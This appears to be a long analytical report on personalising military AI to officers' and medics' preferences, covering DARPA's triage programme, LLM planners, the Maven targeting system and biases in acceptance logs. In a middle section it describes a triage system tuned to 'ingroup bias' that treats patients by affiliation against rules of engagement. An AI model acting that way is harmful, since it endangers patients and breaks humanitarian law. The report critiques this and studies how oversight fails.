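A personalised model learns an officer's bad habits as accurately as the good ones. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead treat differences between people as differences in skill. They assume that everyone follows one ideal strategy for some decisions and one inferior strategy for the rest, in unknown proportions. Their program learns to predict who made each decision, uses that prediction to estimate how likely the decision is to be ideal, recalculates each person's skill, and repeats the process.

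Suppose captain A makes the ideal decision 90% of the time and captain B 30%, and each has contributed the same number of decisions. A made 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, of the ideal decisions and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%, of the inferior ones. If the captains' skill levels are known, the program can use these shares to identify the ideal decisions. But the same records would fit just as well if A were right 10% of the time and B 70%, with the ideal and inferior strategies swapped. Pan and colleagues therefore need an expert to judge at least one decision to determine which case is true. On simulated control tasks, their method did about as well as training on the ideal decisions alone, even when every demonstrator was right only 5% to 15% of the time.

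The assumption of a single ideal strategy is hard to defend for officers. If officer A launches decoys early to protect the crew and officer B waits to save decoys for later attacks, the method would label one of them less skilled. Paleja and colleagues' model would treat both choices as styles, even if B were simply slow. Decisions alone can't show whether the officers differ in priorities or in skill. Scores can help when everybody accepts the scoring rule, as in the game, but then there is less disagreement about priorities to learn.

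*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2025 survey, defines the goal of imitation learning as copying the expert, and the learner is generally not meant to do better. This goal suits some military applications. *Capturing a Commander's decision making style* (Russell, Santos and colleagues, 2017) describes a system designed to recommend what a particular naval commander would probably have done. The system represents the commander's focus and beliefs as a series of mental states, then applies inverse reinforcement learning to the commander's play in an online naval warfare game to infer how rewarding each action seemed to the commander. The researchers planned to compare rational, intuitive and spontaneous styles of decision-making.

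Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* that inferred rewards can distinguish between ways of fighting. They generated combat-game data from three predefined strategies and could tell the strategies apart by the rewards they recovered. Real commanders are less consistent and may change style with the situation, so their strategies should be harder to identify.

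A model of a commander's style could help subordinates who have lost contact with him and need to guess what he would want. It would be less useful to the commander, who already knows what he would usually do. It could also help an enemy. Rucker and colleagues had opponents in mind, and suggest that a side that recognises an overly aggressive strategy in its opponent could set a trap.

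## Matching a triage system to individual decision-makers

A model of a commander's habits gives the commander little new information, but it could be useful if it made decisions in the commander's place. In 2022, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a programme called In the Moment to test this idea on triage. Its researchers measure how an individual medic prioritises casualties, adjust software to prioritise them the same way, and ask whether the medic would let the software decide.

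### Trust without right answers

Developers usually test software against answers that experts agree on. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the programme's call for proposals, assumes that no such answers exist in "difficult domains", where trusted decision-makers disagree and time, information and supplies are short. Without agreed answers, an error rate can't show whether a system is fit for use. DARPA therefore proposed to judge a system by how closely its decision-maker attributes match those of trusted people. These attributes are measured tendencies, such as avoiding risk or favouring patients from one's own unit.

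Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The programme aims at decisions that nobody supervises, and its call for proposals excluded methods that need a person to make the hard choices. Such unsupervised use goes further than decision support, although the same software could rank casualties for a medic to approve.

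The call describes two possible uses. Soldiers with little medical training could rely on a system modelled on a group of experienced medics. In a combat support hospital, the system could follow the senior surgeon in command, who would probably be accountable for its decisions and so would want it to decide as they would. DARPA contrasts both uses with self-driving cars, whose developers fix the trade-offs before anyone buys the car. Rules of engagement and a commander's intent change from one operation to the next, so a military system has to be adjustable after training.

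DARPA (2023) assigned Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology (SoarTech) to measure the attributes, the software company Kitware and the non-profit research institute Parallax to build the algorithms, and the defence contractor CACI to run the evaluation.

### Turning a medic's answers into a profile

In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, SoarTech researchers Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) describe how they measured the weight a medic puts on saving as many lives as possible and the medic's preference for patients who are likely to recover good function. In a typical question, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five actions. A medic who scores high on saving lives treats the casualty with better chances, and one who scores low treats the more critical one.

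The researchers recorded the spread of a medic's scores as well as the average, because a medic who always takes a middle course can have the same average as one who alternates between extremes. They estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but they asked fewer and smoothed the results into a continuous curve.

To score alignment, they compare the medic's curve with the system's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then

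JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In a simplified example, a medic takes the life-saving option in 80% of cases. The divergence from the medic is 0.03 for a system that takes it in 60% of cases and 0.28 for one that takes it in 20%.

The measure compares overall patterns rather than individual cases. A system that also chose the life-saving option 80% of the time would have a divergence of zero, yet it could disagree with the medic on up to 40% of patients. In its call, DARPA asked for systems that show the same attributes in the same contexts, which is a stricter requirement.

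In an early trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues blamed the small number of questions, about 12 per attribute, and scenarios that left people unsure how to apply their own priorities. They added a numerical estimate of injury severity to each case and ran another study, in which alignment predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life.

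The researchers then rescored the same answers using a new method. A separate group had answered both simple trade-off questions and realistic scenarios, which let the researchers estimate how likely each answer was at each level of an attribute. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. But they developed the method because the quality-of-life measure had performed poorly, and they tested it on data from the same study, so the improvement needs to be confirmed with new participants.

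### Steering a language model

Kitware's first method was to describe the desired attribute in the model's instructions. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used 62 triage scenarios in which the answer choices reflected a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion. They asked the model five times to answer as a person high in the attribute and five times as a person low in it. If the target was a high level, they counted each of the first five answers as a vote for the option it chose and each of the other five as a vote against the option it chose.

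With the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, this raised the share of answers matching the target from about 50% to 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. A model that ignores the target scores about 50%, because always picking the same option matches one of two opposite targets. In *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), four later models reached 66% to 75% on the same scenarios with instructions alone. These figures are rough, since only three of the scenarios test whether a model sticks to protocol, and all of the models are now old.

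Kitware's later method takes the choice away from the language model. In Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, the model only scores how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the target. Suppose a medic's target is 0.3 for favouring their own unit and 0.6 for favouring patients who weren't to blame for the incident. Option A scores 0.9 and 0.7, and option B scores 0.1 and 0.2. The distances from the target are

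A: √(0.6² + 0.1²) = 0.61

B: √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45

so the system picks B. A reward model would favour whichever option scored highest, whereas this rule looks for a particular level of each tendency. It also counts both attributes equally. A medic who cared far more about blame than about units would be better matched by A, and the researchers leave such unequal weights to future work.

An officer can inspect the scores to see why the system chose an option. The formula also reduces the influence of the model's own bias, which in these tests favoured options that scored high on moral values. However, accuracy was modest. On two sets of questions unrelated to triage, the method matched the target between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with roughly 50% for random choice.

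### What the medics preferred

The programme's largest published evaluation with military medics comes from CACI and its partners. McVay, de Visser and colleagues presented it as *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* at the Military Health System Research Symposium. The session was scheduled for 5 August 2026 (*DRAFT 2026 Military Health System Research Symposium Agenda*). The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics. They analysed data from 64, and the slides give no reason for the difference.

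The assessment covered four attributes:

- Merit focus is the tendency to set priorities by patients' moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is the tendency to favour patients with closer ties to one's own unit.
- Personal safety is how far a medic puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay is the tendency to look for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

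After the assessment, each participant saw decisions from a system set to a similar profile, one set to a very different profile, and a baseline model with no profile, then rated how much they trusted each. The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 when the systems matched a single attribute and .23 when they matched several. When choosing which system to delegate to, participants picked the aligned one over the baseline 85% of the time.

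Alignment has a correlation of .22 with the trust ratings, so it accounts for about 5% of their variation (.22² = 0.048). This is compatible with a preference of 85% because some people give high ratings to almost everything and others give low ones. These habits add variation to the ratings but don't affect one person's choice between two systems, which only requires liking one slightly better.

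An invented example shows how both figures can be true. If medics rate the aligned system half a point higher than the baseline on average, their general levels of trust have a standard deviation of 1.05 points, and random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.34 points, then the correlation between system and rating is .22 and 85% of medics rate the aligned system higher. If the same total variation were all random error, only about 63% would rate it higher. The 85% therefore means that the preference is common, even though the low correlation makes alignment a poor guide to how much any particular medic will trust a system.

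McVay and colleagues also report that each one-unit increase in alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75. The slides don't define the unit, so this odds ratio can't be converted into a percentage. It is based on 256 choices by 64 people, and one person's choices tend to be similar. If each person had made the same choice every time, the 95% confidence interval around 85% would run from about 74% to 92%.

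DARPA's preliminary goals for this phase were an 85% preference for the aligned system and a correlation of 0.5 between alignment and trust. The programme met the preference goal but apparently fell well short of the correlation goal. The second comparison is inexact because DARPA had specified a different type of correlation.

The baseline was easy to beat because it had no information about the medic. Beating it shows that people prefer decisions like their own to those of a generic model, but not whether they would also prefer them to those of an excellent medic with different priorities. DARPA's original design included a comparison with an experienced human's decisions, but the slides give no results for it.

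### Virtual reality and cyber defence

Choosing between written options is very different from treating casualties, so the researchers also put medics in a virtual-reality scene where they could move and act freely. McVay and colleagues report that the written assessment predicted behaviour there, including the order of treatment, evacuation decisions, how medics tagged casualties, how close they were to casualties and how they reacted to threats. They give no figures, so the size of these effects is unknown.

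*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes an October 2025 trial that used DARPA's tools at two British bases. Medics worked through desktop and virtual-reality scenarios, reviewed the decisions of a "medic", and judged whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the "medic" was AI. Cohn and colleagues also hid this from their participants. Hiding it keeps opinions about AI out of the ratings, but some medics might have refused to delegate had they known a machine was making the decisions. Dstl's account does not include results.

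Progress in cyber defence is harder to find. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* dates the start of the programme's second phase to April 2025 and describes an extension to cybersecurity, where a defender has to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. Kitware was testing software agents in simulated networks. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (January 2026) repeats the plan but reports no cyber results. In August, McVay and colleagues still listed cyber defence as a possible direction for future research.

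### When the preference breaks the rules

The programme's central inference is that people will trust a system that decides as they do, and will delegate decisions to a system they trust. Neither step shows whether the decisions are good. A medic who routinely underestimates internal bleeding may well trust a system that does the same, and that system would never catch the medic's mistake.

The problem is sharpest for affiliation focus. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces on both sides, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic may feel more loyalty to a friend than to a captured enemy, but may not treat the friend first for that reason. Military doctors and medics know this tension well because they owe loyalty to both their patients and their armed force. *Military healthcare ethics: what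 is new* cites Michael Reade's argument that they should keep the same professional ethics in war as their civilian colleagues.

An example from Kitware shows how matching a decision-maker's preferences can conflict with the rules of engagement. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes an army medic with two patients, a soldier from the medic's unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. The rules of engagement require neutral treatment of Americans and non-Americans. The baseline model selects the enemy for treatment, citing these rules. The system with a target of 90 out of 100 for "ingroup bias" selects the soldier because he has the closer affiliation.

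Treating the soldier first might be right, since internal injuries can be more urgent. But the system's reason for choosing him breaks the rule. With that target, it would still treat him first if he had a sprained ankle instead, as long as the model scored that option closer to 90.

The alignment score rewards this behaviour. It is 1 minus the gap between the target and the average attribute value of the chosen options, which ranges from 0 to 1. With a target of 0.9, treating the soldier (value 1.0) scores 0.9 and treating the enemy (value 0.1) scores 0.2. The baseline model scored poorly because it followed the rules of engagement.

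A low target doesn't make the system impartial either, because it would then treat the enemy first, however badly hurt the soldier was. A target of 50 gives no basis for choosing, because the model scored the two options 100 and 0, which are equally far from 50. No target on this scale represents an impartial medic, who ignores affiliation and looks at the wounds.

Merit focus can also override urgency. In another of the poster's examples, one patient set off a bomb and is bleeding massively from the abdomen, while a victim of the blast is bleeding moderately from the arm. The baseline treats the bomber, and the merit-focused system treats the victim. Ravichandran and colleagues show a similar switch from a badly injured thief to a less injured person who had tried to stop him. The system's output described that person as having more "moral merit".

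### How the programme replies

DARPA's call partly answers this objection by specifying that the models should imitate people whom the military already trusts with such decisions. This should exclude incompetent medics, but a skilled and trusted medic may still favour friends, and the programme measures affiliation focus because medics vary in it. The programme is also basic research, and DARPA told bidders not to build the two systems in its examples, so measuring a bias doesn't commit anyone to fielding it.

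Cohn and colleagues on SoarTech's team warn that personalisation can amplify individual biases. For example, a system matched to a medic who puts great weight on quality of life might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. The team argues that personal profiles should complement the standards in medical doctrine and never override them. *From Talk to Triage*, a preprint on this approach to alignment, calls for assessing a system's values and actions as well as people's trust in it.

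DARPA also paid for ethics and policy work from the start. In DARPA's podcast episode *When should machines decide?* (2024), the developers and advisers from the University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses discuss whether it matters that AI reflects trustworthy people's morals, and which characteristics matter most. Under the call, the policy team was to help developers interpret policy and rules of engagement, lead a process for checking the legal and moral implications of design choices, and draft a certification model setting out what a triage algorithm must demonstrate before it is approved, and how to test that.

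Certification is the most promising of these replies because it could require evidence other than trust. One test could give the system pairs of patients who differ only in their uniforms and fail it if the order of treatment changes. Another could compare how many simulated patients would survive under the aligned system, the baseline and a standard protocol. Researchers could run this comparison with Pulse, a physiology simulator that Kitware already uses to generate patients with realistic injuries and vital signs. The evaluation by McVay and colleagues includes neither test.

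A system that respected the Convention could rank patients by medical urgency first and use the medic's profile only where the rules leave room for judgment. The profile could reasonably guide whether to search for more casualties or stay with those already found and, within limits, how much danger to accept. Affiliation couldn't be used even as a tie-breaker, because it isn't a medical reason. Dstl describes its version of the affiliation attribute as a preference between patients with comparable injuries, which reduces the medical harm but still favors some patients on non-medical grounds.

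Repeating the forced choices with such a restricted system would show whether the 85% depends on copying medics' favouritism. If medics still preferred the system to the baseline, the programme could keep most of the benefit without copying anyone's favouritism. If far fewer medics with a strong affiliation focus chose it, that would suggest they had been willing to delegate partly because the original system matched a preference they aren't allowed to act on.

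## Operator feedback in planning trials and fielded systems

DARPA's triage researchers had to question medics at length before they could adjust the software, but an officer using planning software built on large language models can tell it in ordinary sentences what to change. Officers have corrected such planners in trials, and they approve suggestions from targeting software in real wars, but there is little public evidence that the software behaves differently the next time.

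### A planner that follows written comments

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planner from the US Army Research Laboratory that gives GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, the mission, the terrain, every unit's position and excerpts from doctrine. The model drafts several courses of action within seconds. The commander picks one and types comments, and the model revises the plan until the commander approves it.

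The researchers tested the planner in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river and seize an objective. Each version of the planner produced five plans, and they ran each plan ten times. The score rose by 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

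The researchers gave every plan the same two comments to keep the comparison fair. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send the scout unit to one bridge and split the other ground units into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. Average scores rose after the comments and varied less. The best version finished 3.4% below a human expert, who had the advantage of steering the units throughout the game, while the planner gave each unit one order at the start. The planner also lost more friendly units than the expert did.

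The test shows that the model could follow instructions, but not that it learned anything about commanders, because no commander's preferences varied. Five plans that receive the same detailed orders will naturally become more alike, and whoever wrote the orders deserves part of the credit for the higher score. The score also gives friendly and enemy losses equal and opposite weight, so a more cautious commander could get the plan they wanted but a lower score.

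The comments changed only the plan under discussion, because the method relies on text in the model's prompt and doesn't change the model. A commander who asked for more caution in one session would have to ask again in the next, unless someone saved the comment and added it to the prompt. To test for learning, researchers could have several commanders correct plans for one mission, then count how many corrections each commander's version of the system needs on a new mission.

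The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes how soldiers have since used COA-GPT at Project Convergence, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders at several levels can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map. The developers hold regular experiments with soldiers and refine the software in response, so the feedback goes to engineers. The Army doesn't claim that the model learns from individual users, and it gives no results from the exercise.

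Former operators can also shape a model before anyone uses it. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reports that Edgerunner AI had former operators and other experts train its tool WarClaw on military tasks. This may give the software useful expertise, but the priorities it learns are its trainers', and they won't be in the headquarters that uses it.

### Two students against fourteen

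*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the US Army Command and General Staff College, describes a trial there that compared 14 students analysing a mission in the usual way with two others who built a set of AI agents to do the same work. One agent covered the whole order, a second specialised in intelligence, a third combined their results, and a fourth wrote the briefing.

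The 14 students took about five hours. The two people using agents took two hours, including an hour to set up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the students spent about 70 hours of labour in total and the pair spent four.

The quality results are harder to interpret. The AI briefing achieved "60% equivalence" to the human one, or 90% without the graphics-heavy slides. The intelligence section reached only 30% because the agents could describe maps but not draw them. A score of 100% meant an exact match with the staff's products, so any improvement on them would lower the score. The article nevertheless judges the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students'. It doesn't name any independent judges or explain how the percentages were calculated. These omissions matter because the four planners in *MA-Bench* often disagreed even with written pass/fail conditions.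 With one team on each side and one scenario, nobody can separate the software's effect from the students' abilities.

The trial gives an example of correcting such agents. The briefing left out risk assessments, and the authors traced the omission to their instructions to the agents, which can be fixed by adding a sentence. A disagreement over priorities is harder to fix because someone first has to notice it. The authors mention a worry that fluent, orderly text may hide trade-offs that a human staff would have argued about. They think human review deals with this, but two reviewers will have fewer arguments than 14 planners, and the trial didn't measure which trade-offs went undebated.

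### What happens to operators' decisions in Maven

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software and by far the largest source of operator decisions that a learning system could use. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) explains that Maven identifies possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence, and that Anthropic's language model, Claude, helped planners sort the information and set priorities. According to KTVZ, a US television station, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed in a video how the software moves a possible target into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. At each step, someone can presumably pass the target on, drop it or change its details.

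It is unclear what happens to those decisions afterwards. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users and had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran. He didn't mention whether the software keeps users' acceptances, rejections and edits, or whether anyone retrains it on them. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* doesn't mention this either. It announces a newer set of AI agents that will give commanders options "within seconds" and leave every decision to the commanders.

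Officials have been more open about other training data:

- In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the imagery side of Maven, planned to spend more than $700 million on labelled data for systems that recognise objects in images, as Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) reported.
- The agency also used scenarios from the war in Ukraine to improve Maven's algorithms, according to C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*. It hadn't usually trained its models to recognise destroyed equipment.
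- By May 2025, it was starting to train commercial models on its own intelligence reports, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025).
- Stanley's statement includes plans for regional computing centres that would adapt models to local equipment and dialects.

Nearly all of this teaches software what things look like or what people are saying. The label on an image of a missile launcher is a factual claim that a second analyst can check later. Deciding whether to strike the launcher before the radar next to it depends on priorities, and none of these programmes is described as collecting officers' judgements on such questions. The reports come closest, since they may reflect what analysts thought worth reporting.

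Officers have given designers direct feedback, as they did with COA-GPT. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven through a series of exercises. Automatic learning from corrections would be technically easy to add. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2024) describe a tool that draws boxes around objects in images, lets users correct the boxes, and retrains on the corrections. *Operator Feedback*, from the civilian software company Roboflow, documents a more cautious arrangement, in which a reviewer looks at each image that operators have commented on and decides whether to add it to the training data. A military version could work the same way, but outsiders would need comparable documentation to know whether one exists.

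### A thousand targets in a day

Defense One (2026), drawing on military fact sheets and statements, reported that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is one every 86 seconds on average. A single officer approving them all in turn could not have examined them properly, but several officers working in parallel might have.

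But staffs work in parallel. If each target took two hours to review, about 83 reviews would be in progress at any moment (1,000 × 2 / 24), and according to Stanley's statement, hundreds of people use Maven at the same time. Much of the work was also done earlier. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said planning against these targets had taken months and in some cases years, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The pace then slowed. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the war, lists more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, an average of about 350 a day.

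The 86-second figure measures how fast the strikes came, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how long anyone spent on each target. But Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes the first day's total as ten times what the military could process before Maven, and questions how much scrutiny was realistic at that speed. Stanley says Maven helped cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but does not specify how much of that time was saved in searching for targets and how much in checking them.

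Targets prepared long in advance can also go out of date. Asia Times reports that a strike during this period hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. It cites a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible. Just Security refers to later reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, but notes that the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation.

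Whether AI played any part in the strike on the school is unknown. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found no confirmation either way. A group of Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked. The director of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the strike had almost certainly hit the coordinates it was given, and that the main problem was how close the school stood to a military site, not AI.

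If an officer approves a target based on outdated intelligence, the log entry looks the same as one for a correct approval. A system that learned from the log would count the approval as a success until someone corrected the entry.

### What Congress heard in September

Chatham House reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. This appears to be the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission describes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, at which the witnesses included staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights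 Watch and the Carnegie Endowment.

Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, because a person can make the final decision without checking much of what led to it. But the witnesses were warning about a risk, which isn't evidence that officers approved any particular strike in Iran without checking it. Establishing that would require records of what the software suggested, what the officer could see, and how long the officer took.

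Congress doesn't seem to have had such records. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that early in the war, leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out what lawmakers should ask about AI in targeting in *Questions for Congress*.

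The military itself may lack some records of AI use. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, a critical commentary, reports that the department was asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, and replied that it could not determine whether AI had been involved. If it could not, nobody could have connected the results of those strikes to the software's suggestions and used them to correct the software.

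### How an acceptance log misleads

Suppose a system does keep a log and learns from it. Each time it suggests plan A over plan B, some officers are too busy to compare the two and accept A. Call their share u, for unchecked. The others compare the plans and pick A with probability p. Then

acceptance rate = u + (1 − u)p

Suppose u is 0.8, so 80% of officers accept A without comparing it with B, and officers who compare the plans pick A only 30% of the time. Officers will then accept A in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%, of logged cases. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the log with β at 1 would put A 1.8 points above B, whereas fitting it only to the choices of officers who compared the plans would put A 0.85 points below B.

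More data won't correct this, and retraining makes it worse. The system will recommend plans like A more often, and hurried officers will accept those as well. It will seldom suggest B, so the log will contain few cases where B could do better. The developers may take the high acceptance rate as proof that officers are happy with the software.

The developers could in principle correct for unchecked acceptances by solving the equation for p, but the result depends heavily on u. With the same 86% acceptance rate, estimating u at 0.7 gives a p of 53%, so the officers appear to prefer A slightly, while estimating u at 0.85 gives a p of 7%.

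Rejections and edits show officers' preferences more reliably than acceptances do. In this simple model, only an officer who compared the plans rejects one, and an officer who edits a plan has shown which version they prefer. However, officers have less time to edit under pressure, so a system that learned only from edits would mostly learn what they prefer when they have more time.

### How often people accept without checking

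Automation bias varies a good deal between people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the figures don't carry over to a headquarters. But if officers vary in a similar way, a single value of u for a whole staff will be wrong for most of its members, and the right value for each officer may change as they gain experience with the software.

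People don't always defer to a system's advice. The nurses advised by the apprenticeship scheduling program rejected most of its deliberately poor recommendations, though a plausible plan based on outdated intelligence would be harder to catch than some of those recommendations.

The same technique could measure u among officers. In an exercise, the software would occasionally offer a plan that anyone who read it would reject. The share of these plans that officers accepted would give a rough estimate of how often they accept plans without checking them. Officers may check more carefully, however, if they know that some plans are deliberately bad. Nobody should do this in a real operation.

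### Recording the officer's choice first

A more direct remedy is to have officers enter their own choice before the software shows its suggestion. The system can then record two useful things, a choice the suggestion can't have influenced and whether the officer later changed it. An officer may switch out of deference to the software, or because it showed that a bridge is down.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and they took no longer over the task. This is encouraging for collecting preferences, but in an operation, rejecting good advice could matter more than the quality of the log.

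Time is the other obstacle. A staff comparing three plans over an afternoon can easily write down a first choice before seeing the software's suggestion, but a destroyer's crew with nine to 20 seconds can't. An analyst reacting to targets that only the software has found can't either, because there is nothing to choose until the suggestion appears.

A headquarters wouldn't need to record officers' first choices for every decision. If officers recorded them for 100 randomly selected decisions and chose A in 30, the standard error would be under five percentage points. That sample would reveal the problem, which can't be seen in thousands of logged acceptances. The decisions would have to be selected at random, because officers would probably volunteer their first choices only when they had time to spare.

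In exercises, designers could also choose at random which plan the software recommends. Hurried officers would then accept A and B about equally often, so their habit of accepting the recommendation would make the comparison less clear without favoring either plan. In the earlier example, officers would end up with A in 46% of cases instead of 86%. The results would greatly understate the preference for B but would still show that officers prefer it.

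## Combining the judgments of several officers

Asking officers for their own choices before showing them a suggestion gives a cleaner record of their judgment, but those choices will often conflict, and the system still has to make one recommendation. Aggregation combines several people's judgments into a single label, score or plan. Researchers have studied it mainly with theorems and simulated users, and hardly at all with officers.

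### What pooling hides

Suppose 100 officers in a headquarters each compare plans A and B, and 60 pick A. The Bradley-Terry model scores A above B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 at β = 1. It gives the same result for one officer who wavers and picks A 60% of the time, and for a group in which 20 officers firmly prefer A and the other 80 have no preference but split evenly when made to choose. In the first case, the officers have a dispute to settle. The wavering officer needs more time or information, and for the indifferent officers the choice hardly matters.

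Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous either/or answers can tell these cases apart. Asking the same people twice can separate conviction from wavering:

(chance that two officers disagree) − (chance that one officer disagrees with their own earlier answer) = τ/2

Here τ (tau) measures how much the officers' settled preferences vary. Two officers drawn from the split headquarters disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but no officer changes their own answer, so τ is 0.96. If every officer wavered 60 to 40, the chance of two officers disagreeing and the chance of one officer changing their answer would both be 48%, and τ would be zero. A few repeats are enough to tell these cases apart. If ten officers each answer twice and nobody switches, wavering is very unlikely, because ten waverers would all repeat their answers only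 about 0.1% of the time. A "no preference" button lets indifferent officers say so.

The proof assumes that an officer's first and second answers are related only through the officer's underlying leaning. Officers who remember their first answer and want to look consistent would repeat it even when unsure, and so appear more certain than they are. A system should therefore space out the repeated questions or disguise them. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data.

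### How a reward model counts votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but that the learning system doesn't receive. In an anonymous log, the officer's identity is hidden context, and so is a patrol report that only some officers have read. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the votes against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs.

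The Borda winner can lose a head-to-head vote against another plan. Suppose three officers rank the plans A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Plan A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so its average vote share is 0.6. Plan B gets 0.4 against A but 1.0 against C, for an average of 0.7, so B is the Borda winner. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores B about 0.31 above A and predicts that 58% of officers would prefer B to A, although 60% of them prefer A.

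B may well be the better recommendation, since two officers rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But the designer probably didn't mean to choose a voting rule. An and Du (2026) make this point about reward models in general in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of how learning systems combine preferences. Under this rule, a staff officer can also change the choice between two serious plans by adding a weak third one. If nobody had drafted plan C, the same officers' votes would have put A ahead by 0.41. The three officers who favour A could make it win by falsely ranking B last, which would cut B's average to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people have this incentive to misreport.

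Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so eight officers who think option A is slightly better will outvote two who think it would be a disaster. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover people's average utility from comparisons alone. They don't recommend just giving strong feelings more weight, because catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

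One remedy gives each option a range of scores instead of a single score. Its developers tested it on chatbot ratings in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two, so the model's output showed that relevant information was missing. In a headquarters, a wide range could flag a plan for discussion, but an anonymous log still wouldn't show whether the staff disagreed or were just unsure.

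### Weighting people without an answer key

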